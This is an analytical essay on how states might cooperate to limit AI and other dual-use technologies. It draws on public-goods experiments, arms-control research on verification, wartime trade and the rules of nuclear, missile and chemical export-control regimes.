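For AI, the more important kind of threshold may be one that nobody wants to cross. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost each member €15. Before deciding, the players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

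In one version, everyone knew the threshold and the size of the loss. In another, the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20. In a third, the threshold was uncertain, anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after the players had contributed. In the fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

| What was uncertain | Mean contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
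|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

The difference comes from the payoffs. With a known threshold of 150, the obvious plan is for each player to contribute 15 chips, at a cost of €6. A player who contributes nothing saves €6 but causes a loss of €15, so nobody has a reason to defect as long as the others contribute their share. With an uncertain threshold, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Including the usual €0.05 return, a player who contributes a €1 chip gets back €0.20, although the ten players together gain €2. Uncertainty therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma with a return of 0.20.

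Uncertainty about the threshold also affected whether players kept their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent contributed less than they had pledged, even though the average pledge was slightly higher.

Cooperation can survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails once the range passes a dividing line. Players behaved very differently on either side of that line. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the line would fall at a range of about 16 chips, because each expensive chip would then be just worth its price to the player buying it. Even a very uncertain threshold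 seems better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

The parallel with AI applies more to mutual restraint than to supplier denial. Nobody knows what level of AI capability would bring disaster, or whether there is a single such level. If the United States and China both knew that building a system above a certain level would bring disaster on both, neither would gain by building it, and they could hold to that limit with little enforcement. Without that knowledge, each advance may add a little to a shared risk, while most of its commercial and military benefits go to the country that makes it. Barrett and Dannenberg's players faced the same incentive when they didn't know the threshold.

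Negotiators could agree on a numerical limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a system. Inspectors could check it, but it wouldn't recreate the game with a known threshold, where the catastrophe was the penalty for falling short. A country that slightly exceeded a negotiated cap would probably suffer no disaster, so the parties would have to punish violations themselves.

The experiment may even overstate the prospects for cooperation on AI. In the game, the other players could make up for one who contributed too little by buying more chips themselves, but restraint by other AI developers cannot offset a single developer who crosses a dangerous line. The players also knew that the catastrophe would cost each of them at least €10, and uncertainty about how much more they might lose did not hurt cooperation. Some governments, however, may think that the loss from advanced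 AI could be zero, and they have no shared interest to protect.

### Does punishment help?

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators change the incentives when fear of disaster isn't enough. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. A country that would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by free riding will want to join, provided it expects the others to join too.

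Laboratory evidence on punishment is less encouraging. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest experiments in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and the return on contributions. They ran each game with and without an option to pay to reduce another player's earnings.

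Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment in the first wave of games, and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. But each act of punishment takes money from both the punisher and the punished. Average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns by contributing nothing and 1 is what it earns by contributing everything. They fell from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

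Communication between players was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. How much a punishment harmed its target, relative to what the punisher spent, hardly mattered. This suggests that a leading state should worry less about the severity of its penalties than about whether its allies understand and accept the rule behind them. The inference is loose, though, because these players were equals who punished one another, while Washington can threaten smaller allies that have little power to punish it. Washington also avoids the expense of punishing when a threat works, whereas the players often carried theirs out.

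Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, where more money is at stake. In joint-liability microfinance, a group of borrowers is responsible for repaying a shared loan, so each can be tempted to leave repayment to the others. *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment* (Foster, Postma and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 estimates from the literature and found that measures of punishment had the strongest positive association with repayment. Results varied widely between studies, and an association cannot show that punishment caused borrowers to repay.

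### From students to governments

The small sums at stake are probably a more serious weakness of this evidence than the use of students. Struwe and colleagues found that members of the British public contributed about as much as Austrian students. But players in the cash sessions run by Isaac and colleagues earned only about $20 each, and a person may give up a few dollars out of decency where a government wouldn't give up billions in exports. Unlike players, ministers also answer to companies and voters, and they can offer each other payments or rewrite the rules.

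A deeper limitation is that the experimenter has usually solved two of the three problems in advance. The instructions tell the players that the common pot is worth something, so they share an interest in filling it, and the computer counts their contributions correctly. Only free riding remains. The games are good evidence that people free ride more over time when cooperation pays them less, but they do not show how often a real coalition fails because its members lack a shared interest or cannot measure contributions accurately.

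It is also hard to predict how a result will carry over to a new setting. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict how groups would do with punishment in 20 new versions of the game. The academics were no more accurate than the laypeople, and neither group's average forecast was much better than assuming the same result in every version. An export-control coalition differs from any of these games far more than the games differ from each other.

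None of these experiments tested whether voters or firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands or Germany would accept the cost of restricting technology sales to China. A general poll on attitudes to China wouldn't settle this, because people can favour restrictions in principle without having decided how much loss they would accept. A useful survey would state the expected loss in sales or jobs and vary it between respondents to see how quickly support falls as the loss grows.

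The survey would also vary what respondents are told the other suppliers will do. A respondent who supports a ban that binds every supplier, but wants to keep selling if the others will hold back anyway, is a free rider. One who supports the ban unless a foreign competitor would take the orders is worried about backfilling. One who opposes it in every case, even when the cost is low, probably doesn't share the interest behind it.

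## Arms control compared across twenty-four technologies

In the laboratory games, a computer counted every contribution correctly, but governments have to find out for themselves whether others are keeping an agreement. The places they need to look are also full of unrelated secrets. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, argues that this problem explains much of why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others, and tests the argument on twenty-four technologies, from machine guns to satellites.

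### Seeing enough, but not too much

Rivals who sign an agreement need enough openness to catch each other cheating, but openness also lets an enemy see where to strike. Distinguishability determines how closely inspectors have to look, and integration determines how much an enemy could learn from their visits.

Distinguishability depends on whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, are made differently or are deployed differently, and on how long it would take to convert one into the other. Battleships had heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carried, so foreign intelligence services could recognise them from a distance. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing.

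Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by how many tasks a technology performs and how cheap it is, and they score it separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. If two countries banned armed drones, an inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones would also learn about the country's capacity to build other military drones, and might see a power system that a foreign competitor would like to copy. An inspector at a nuclear power station, by contrast, would learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

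If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike but it is confined to a few isolated places, states can accept intrusive inspections there. If the technology is widespread but its military version is easy to recognise, they can do without inspections or restrict them tightly. When the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating exposes more than the inspected country will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" of arms control.

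### Twenty-nine episodes

To avoid picking convenient examples, Vaynman and Volpe included every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for one, since about 1760. They drew on existing lists of military technologies and checked their own list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed over time, so the twenty-four yield twenty-nine episodes. They used a common codebook to score each episode high or low on both dimensions. Then they searched treaties and negotiating records for signs that difficulty detecting violations, or fear of exposing secrets, had narrowed the options. They relied on case studies and did not run a statistical test.

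| Can observers tell the uses apart? | Integration | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | Agreements on both |
| Yes | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| No | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
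| No | High | 5: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Almost none; the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing system of verification |

The sixteen episodes in the second row are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that civilian value makes limits fragile. Ships and aircraft are essential to commerce, yet states have repeatedly limited warships and combat aircraft. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but provided for no inspections. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let inspectors count aircraft and armoured vehicles but restricted when and where the inspectors could go.

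Nuclear technology is an example of how states can limit weapons even when civilian and military uses look alike. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 prohibited additional countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but let them keep producing fissile material if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check how they used it. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal nuclear know-how. But they mentioned no risk to the rest of their armed forces and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

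The result for the dead zone depends heavily on how chemical weapons are coded. Chemical and biological weapons both have a narrow military role, and both are related to civilian technologies used across much of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the low-integration group because the weapons' military role is narrow, but they put modern biotechnology in the high-integration group. If they had scored chemicals by their civilian uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which provides for inspections, would count as a success in the dead zone. Because the dead zone contains only five episodes, one such success would noticeably weaken the pattern.

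### How missiles came to look different from space rockets

In 1964 the United States proposed that the superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Both countries used the same kinds of rocket for warheads and satellites, so the freeze would have required close monitoring of their space programmes. According to Vaynman and Volpe, each side would have had to declare its rocket factories, announce its production plans and every launch, let foreign observers examine each rocket before launch, and explain what each space booster was for. The proposal would not have limited the number of boosters, but the requirement to explain their purpose would have stopped either side from stockpiling them and converting them into missiles.

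The Soviet Union refused the inspections and the talks failed. The United States could already see the relevant sites by satellite. In 1962 its intelligence analysts reported that they had identified the main facilities of the Soviet space programme. They also reported that the programme shared boosters and launch sites with the military, which meant they could see the rockets without knowing what they were for.

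By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had diverged. Both superpowers moved their missiles from open launch pads into hardened silos in remote places, and later put some on mobile launchers, so that they could survive an attack and fire at short notice. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier loads, kept using liquid fuel, and stood for days on well-known pads waiting for good weather. In 1971 American analysts could easily tell the Soviet missile force from the space programme. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT negotiations of that decade produced the first limits on long-range missiles. Military planners and space agencies had improved distinguishability as a by-product of decisions they made for other reasons.

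Other things changed too. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, satellites had improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. Vaynman and Volpe answer the point about satellites by noting that the analysts of 1971 credited differences between the rockets themselves. Parity is harder to dismiss, because in 1964 the Soviet Union expected to catch up soon and had good reason to refuse a freeze that would have preserved its inferiority. American officials also privately feared that inspectors would learn too much about US warheads, which suggests that Washington would not have carried out its own proposal. The parties' interest in a limit therefore grew at about the same time as their ability to check it, and this one case can't show which mattered more.

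Satellites are a better comparison because they changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, observers could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned strategic weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and companies both depended on satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. During those years they also signed SALT II and the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles, so general hostility cannot easily explain the failure over satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much.

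### Why the data leave out chips

The twenty-four technologies do not include computer chips. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components, technologies that enable or enhance weapons, support systems such as railways, and means of production. Chips are components, and lithography machines are means of production. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast that it will be almost impossible to control extends their theory to a kind of technology they excluded from the test.

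Vaynman and Volpe also scored some excluded technologies as an illustration. They rated semiconductors, high-performance computers, electricity and the internal combustion engine as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the same as the technologies in the dead zone. Including them would have made the theory look better, since states have hardly even considered agreements to limit these technologies among themselves. But Vaynman and Volpe think this would exaggerate the effect of technology. They argue that states have little to gain from mutual restraint on semiconductors or engines, and that competition can leave both sides better off.

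This research decision is sensible, but it complicates using the study to explain why chips are hard to limit. If rivals gain little from mutual restraint on ordinary chips, they have no shared interest in a limit, so the difficulty of inspection is irrelevant. They may share an interest in limiting the most advanced AI, because unrestrained competition could endanger both sides.

The study is also less informative about supplier denial than about mutual restraint. Vaynman and Volpe count the supplier groups for nuclear and missile technology as arms control agreements because a member breaks the rules by selling. But they warn that these groups cover many technologies at once and that bargaining within alliances may matter more in such groups.

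### Hard to check, or costly to give up?

Other scholars argue that arms control fails because states refuse to limit weapons that promise a military advantage. Another explanation is that a country unsure what a technology will be able to do may prefer to keep developing it. Vaynman and Volpe reply that states have failed to limit weapons even when restraint seemed to benefit both sides, that treaties can include flexible terms to deal with uncertainty, and that some well-understood weapons escaped control. These replies show that neither explanation is sufficient, but they don't show that either is unimportant, because the study does not score each technology for military value or uncertainty and compare the effects.

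Lost civilian benefits are a more serious rival explanation, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of the difficulty of checking. If observers can recognise a warship, governments can limit warships and leave merchant ships alone. Such a limit is easy to check and has almost no effect on civilian trade. If the military and civilian versions are the same object, a limit is hard to check and is also likely to restrict civilian use. Integration is also tied to civilian value, because a technology with many uses is usually worth a lot of money. If governments cared only about lost civilian benefits, we would therefore expect much the same pattern of success and failure. Vaynman and Volpe do consider one economic cost, the theft of trade secrets during inspections, but they don't measure lost sales or forgone uses.

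The negotiating records help because they show that officials complained about verification, though the officials may have had other motives. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to warn that opponents of an agreement can exploit real technical doubts. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to tolerate. A government that mainly wanted to protect a profitable industry could likewise insist on a standard of proof that no inspector could meet.

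The best test of the two explanations would be an agreement that was easy to check but required states to give up a large civilian benefit. None of the successes that Vaynman and Volpe describe clearly fits. The nuclear treaty is closer to the opposite case, because its members can continue their civilian programmes under inspection. This suggests that states can overcome poor distinguishability when they don't have to give up much civilian use.

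Germany after the First World War offers a rare example of a limit on means of production, although the victors imposed it. Allied inspectors had to separate machinery for making weapons from machinery for general use, and many of some 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. Germany argued that it needed its factories to pay reparations. The Allies left many of the machine tools in place, so inspectors had to keep returning without warning to check whether anyone had converted them. One firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The two explanations reinforced each other in this case, because the machines' civilian value was a reason to leave them in place, which made cheating harder to detect.

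Commercial interests can also help an agreement. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical companies could have lost up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut them out of regulated markets. This risk to their civilian trade gave them a reason to accept inspections. The incentive works only if member countries control enough of the market to make exclusion costly.

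### Where AI computing clusters belong

The same chapter places AI firmly in the dead zone and rejects the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors could stay within an isolated industry, whereas AI inspectors would probably need to see models' algorithms, training data and planned uses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel and make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might have to run military AI on special hardware or isolated networks, or give it a cryptographic mark. The cartel would deny advanced military AI to countries that did not follow its rules.

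The rocket model for this proposal has a weakness. A country that gave up protective silos to disguise its missiles would make the missiles easier to destroy. A cryptographic mark has no military value, so a cheating country would lose nothing by leaving it off. Separate hardware might be a more useful signal if armed forces wanted it for security anyway. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if a cheating country's secret lead would be short and give it a limited advantage.

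They also argue that no single country could impose the rules, because AI lacks the chokepoints found in technologies that depend on specialised factories. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American chip controls. But the market for EUV machines plainly has a chokepoint, and DeepSeek's success shows only that the controls leaked or that developers found ways around them.

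In 2026, Daley placed the large clusters of chips on which companies train AI models "uneasily between" fixed missiles and biotechnology. A cluster has thousands of chips and needs a great deal of power and cooling, so it is hard to hide. But the same cluster can run commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

A cluster is much easier to see than to classify as military or civilian. An analyst looking at a data centre today is in roughly the same position as the American analysts who looked at Soviet launch sites in 1962. Negotiators could avoid the question of purpose by limiting every cluster or training run above a certain size. That would make inspection easier, but it would also restrict civilian research and products. A limit on military use alone would spare the civilian economy, but inspectors would have to find out what each cluster was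 doing. The two-dimensional theory tends to obscure this trade-off between easier verification and civilian benefits.

A milder agreement might avoid part of this dilemma. Daley considers one under which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold and let monitors track it, with no cap on what they build. Most civilian work could continue, but monitoring could still expose secrets. To confirm the size of a run, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and workload details, which could also show them how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which sites serve its security agencies. Better analysis software would help monitors catch cheating, but also infer more from the same data. Countries that feared this might share less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and prompt demands for further access.

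The threshold would also become outdated. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, and some recent models become more capable when given extra computation during use, without a new training run. Monitors could confirm that everybody was obeying the rule even as the threshold became a less reliable measure of danger.

Engineers are trying to find ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concedes that computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, and proposes using the data that pass in and out of a cluster as evidence of what it has been doing. If such methods work, states could better tolerate low distinguishability, because a monitor could test a specific claim without seeing everything else. In Daley's view, it is still a conjecture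 that any system could do this reliably against a hostile state.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that it is a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapon, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the industrial inputs to it, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. The institute adds that China is behind in the most important models and the hardware to run them, so China gains by slowing everyone else down. This second argument concerns the parties' interests and would hold even if inspectors could see everything. Daley agrees that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring.

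These writers disagree less about the two dimensions than it seems. They all treat computing power or AI as having many uses. Their dispute is over whether monitors can use the visibility of large clusters without learning too much, and whether the leading countries want a limit at all.

### What countries sell to their enemies

If losing civilian trade weakens limits, the effect should be smallest in wartime, when a government has the strongest reason to deny its rival anything useful. Mariya Grinberg's *Trade in War* examines wartime trade in conflicts from the Crimean War to the present. Countries at war often keep trading with each other, directly or through neutral countries, and decide product by product what to allow.

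A government can safely sell goods that the enemy won't be able to turn into military strength before the war ends, so the longer it expects the war to last, the more goods become dangerous to sell. It may keep up even a dangerous trade if ending it would ruin an important industry and so weaken the country's defences in the long run. But it will sacrifice more of its own economy when the stakes of the war are higher.

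Britain expected the First World War to be short. It banned exports of guns, ammunition, aeroplanes and surgical bandages to the enemy, but for a time it permitted exports of machine guns, shipbuilding materials and tools for digging trenches. British planners thought machine guns were useful only in a war of attrition. Britain also allowed exports of cotton, jute and steel, because Germany would need time to put them to military use.

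As the war went on, Britain extended its prohibitions to earlier stages of the supply chain. It banned military saddles and harnesses at the outset, the leather for them in October 1914, the metal fittings in July 1915, and harness-making machines only in December 1917. Among 966 products that Britain stopped from reaching the enemy, it took an average of about nine months to ban finished goods, a year for intermediate goods and a year and a half for raw materials.

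Economic value also made states reluctant to cut off trade, even with wartime enemies. Before the First World War, Germany was Britain's main foreign supplier of sugar and coal-tar dyes, and *Trade in War* describes how officials protected both trades at first. Even during heavy fighting, Britain licensed imports of German hosiery needles because its textile industry could not do without them. It did not cut off all trade until 1 October 1918, about six weeks before the Armistice. In 1917, Germany also sold dyes to enemy countries at exorbitant prices to earn foreign currency and keep its dye industry alive, because it believed its submarines would win the war within six months.

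The evidence for speed is stronger than the evidence for economic value. Grinberg could rank products by their place in the supply chain, but she had no measure of how much each contributed to British revenue. The sugar, dyes and needles are telling examples, but they don't amount to a systematic test.

British officials also worried about backfilling. Before the war, the Board of Trade argued that a ban would hand Britain's trade to neutral countries without hurting Germany. It thought a ban could work against a minor trading country that depended on Britain as a customer, but Germany was too large and had too many neutral neighbours. The Admiralty disagreed and wanted to cut off Germany's supplies from all countries, chiefly by blockade.

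The same considerations have shaped the coalition's sanctions on Russia since 2022. Grinberg, in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, reports that the United States added goods for defence production to its sanctions once it expected a longer war, then intermediate goods, and after about fifteen months raw materials such as rubber and plastics. In the first year, American integrated circuits still reached Russian firms through Turkish intermediaries. The allies made unequal sacrifices, protecting trade that mattered to them. Belgium delayed a ban on Russian diamonds for two years, several European countries kept buying Russian nuclear fuel, and the United States kept importing palladium. Grinberg attributes these exceptions to the war's fairly low stakes for Western countries.

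These findings apply only loosely to peacetime controls on chips. *Trade in War* notes that a peacetime embargo on high technology has to continue indefinitely, because the target can catch up as soon as it ends. Governments also can't use wartime powers such as blockade to stop other countries from filling the orders. And without a war, they have no expected end date against which to judge how quickly a product becomes dangerous. A harness-making machine seemed harmless to a government that expected to win within a year, but a lithography machine sold in peacetime may produce chips for many years. Allies may agree that such a machine will eventually help China's armed forces but disagree about how soon that will matter. An ally that expects no conflict for decades may see little reason to give up the sale.

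## Stricter and looser rules inside the same regimes

Vaynman and Volpe compared agreements that different countries made at different times. Export-control groups allow a closer comparison, because within each group the same governments set the rules for both weapons-specific and dual-use items. If civilian markets make restraint harder, these governments should be slower to limit dual-use items and should accept looser rules for them.

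### The two nuclear lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of 48 governments that coordinate their nuclear export controls. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. The year before, India had set off a nuclear explosion, which showed that a country could misuse technology imported for peaceful purposes. In 1978 the group published its "trigger list" of nuclear materials, reactors, enrichment plants and other equipment made specifically for nuclear use. Selling an item on the list triggers a requirement for safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting.

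The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a list of dual-use items only in 1992. The list includes industrial equipment, materials and test instruments, according to the group's *Guidelines Part 2*. Suppliers had discussed such "grey areas" in the 1970s but could not agree on them. They acted after discovering that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had made illicit use of dual-use imports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* does not name the country but explains that its secret weapons programme bought items the rules did not cover and used them to build items on the trigger list.

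A buyer can get around any limit on weapons-specific items in this way. To prevent this, suppliers have to control the machines that make those items, which usually have more civilian customers than the items themselves. Governments face the same problem when they extend controls from chips to chipmaking equipment.

The fourteen-year delay is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks. In the 1970s the suppliers also failed to agree to sell trigger-list items only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. They adopted that condition in Warsaw in 1992, at the same meeting where, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1992), 27 countries agreed on the dual-use list. The suppliers tightened both sets of rules in response to Iraq's programme.

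The rules for the two lists are still very different. The table compares the rules for sales to countries without nuclear weapons, using the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) for the trigger list and the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) for the dual-use list.

| | Trigger list | Dual-use list |
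|---|---|---|
| Promise about use | The buyer's government formally rules out any nuclear explosive | The end user states where and how it will use the item, and the supplier gets an assurance against use in nuclear explosives or uninspected nuclear work |
| IAEA safeguards | Must cover all the country's peaceful nuclear activities, with narrow exceptions | One factor for the supplier to consider |
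| Resale | The next buyer must give the same assurances, and the most sensitive items need the supplier's consent | Needs the supplier's consent if the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines |

The rules are stricter still for uranium enrichment, which can produce material for bombs. The buyer's country must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it. Suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20 percent, and try to deliver the equipment in a form the buyer can't copy.

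A rule that leaves more to each government's judgement gives competitors more room to undercut one another. NSG members therefore tell each other when they refuse a dual-use export, and they do not approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that refused, though they remain free to disagree. According to the group's own history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), its guidelines are not legally binding and each government decides on its own licences.

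These controls also cost suppliers fairly little. According to the same history, members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards. As Casey notes, suppliers designed the nuclear, missile and chemical groups to target behaviour rather than particular countries. Chip controls, by contrast, target China, one of the toolmakers' biggest customers. The NSG's survival is therefore weak evidence about whether suppliers would give up such a large customer.

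### Missiles and drones

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its Category I mainly covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their major subsystems, and the facilities that produce them. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* prescribe "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and rule out exports of the production facilities. A government that makes a rare exception must get a binding commitment from the buyer's government and take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only as stated.

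Category II contains less sensitive and dual-use components, as well as drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload. Members consider these exports case by case and have much more freedom to approve them.

The stricter category has been under pressure since 2017, when the United States began asking other members to relax the rules for drones. It revised its proposal several times in response to their concerns. In July 2020 it unilaterally began treating some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km per hour as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The Biden administration kept this policy. In January 2025 it also allowed more flexible review of some Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for partners with strong export controls, according to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control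 Regime Reform*. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports.

The motive was largely commercial. An American official told Reuters that the change would stop the United States from ceding the market to Turkey and China (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Reuters also reported that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones that Saudi Arabia had requested.

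These drones are military aircraft for military buyers, so commercial pressure can weaken a limit even without a civilian market. In the worked example, the profit from a sale matters, not whether the customer is an airline or an air force. China never joined the MTCR, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and American restraint was worth less if China would sell similar drones.

Washington had also come to see less danger in these sales. The Congressional Research Service cites RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 that played down the risk of buyers turning drones into cruise missiles for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and argues that supplying more American missiles and drones to selected countries would improve security. Someone who believes this has no reason to support the limit. But the former State Department official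 Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for missiles.

The United States has loosened its controls on small civilian drones much further. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) removed the licence requirement for exporting commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a wider export-control group. The bureau cited "broad foreign availability" and expected only 30 fewer licence applications a year. A broader rule in August lets companies export most drones with less than three hours' endurance and a range below 300 km to most destinations without a licence, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*.

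Both rules kept the stricter missile-technology controls on drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The government also kept tighter controls on small drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, because an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove the sensitive part. Washington has thus relaxed its rules for both large military drones and small commercial ones, but it still requires individual approval for the large ones and none for many of the small ones.

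### Chemicals sorted by commercial use

Industry uses many of the chemicals that can serve as weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them by purpose rather than outright. Any toxic chemical, including one not yet invented, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

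The convention's three schedules determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to routine inspection. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, which have little or no peaceful use, and each country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Countries may produce as much of these as they like, subject to declarations and some inspections. They may also export them to countries outside the convention if the buyer's government certifies the use, but they may not export Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals to those countries.

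The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly uses commercial volume as one criterion for sorting chemicals, which is unusually direct evidence that governments accept looser rules where civilian trade is large. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers use it to make plastics and pesticides. Armies also used chlorine as a weapon in that war, and it is not in any schedule. Using either chemical to poison people is still illegal, but governments accepted looser monitoring of the chemicals themselves.

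Suppliers also coordinate their chemical exports through the Australia Group, an informal body formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. If one member refuses an export, other members must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This "no undercut" rule is aimed at backfilling. The government that refused learns of the competing sale and can object, but the other government may still approve it. The rule offers less protection when no government has formally refused the sale, for example because the company expected a refusal and didn't apply.

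### Danger or civilian value?

Items on the strict lists are usually both more dangerous and less commercially valuable, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the difference is due to civilian value. The MTCR's members, for example, reserve Category I for items of "greatest sensitivity". In the worked example, such items would combine a small profit with a large harm, either of which would make restraint easier.

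A few cases help to separate the effect of danger from that of civilian demand. Space launchers have a modest civilian market, but the danger posed by their similarity to missiles outweighed it, and the MTCR puts them in Category I. Manned aircraft can also carry nuclear weapons, but the MTCR's guidelines do not cover them at all. This may be partly because missiles are harder to intercept, but it is hard to imagine governments accepting a strong presumption against selling airliners. Phosgene and chlorine also suggest that a large enough civilian market can lead to looser rules, even for proven weapons.

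The lists may also understate the effect of civilian value, because they leave out many of the goods for which suppliers would find a limit hardest to sustain. According to the NPT Briefing Book, the NSG's dual-use list includes only items that are both "significant" and "controllable". A useful machine that dozens of countries make and sell freely would probably fail the second test.

### Weapons limits that failed or loosened

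A limit on a weapon with no civilian market can still fail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The programme produced anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western intelligence learned its full extent only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

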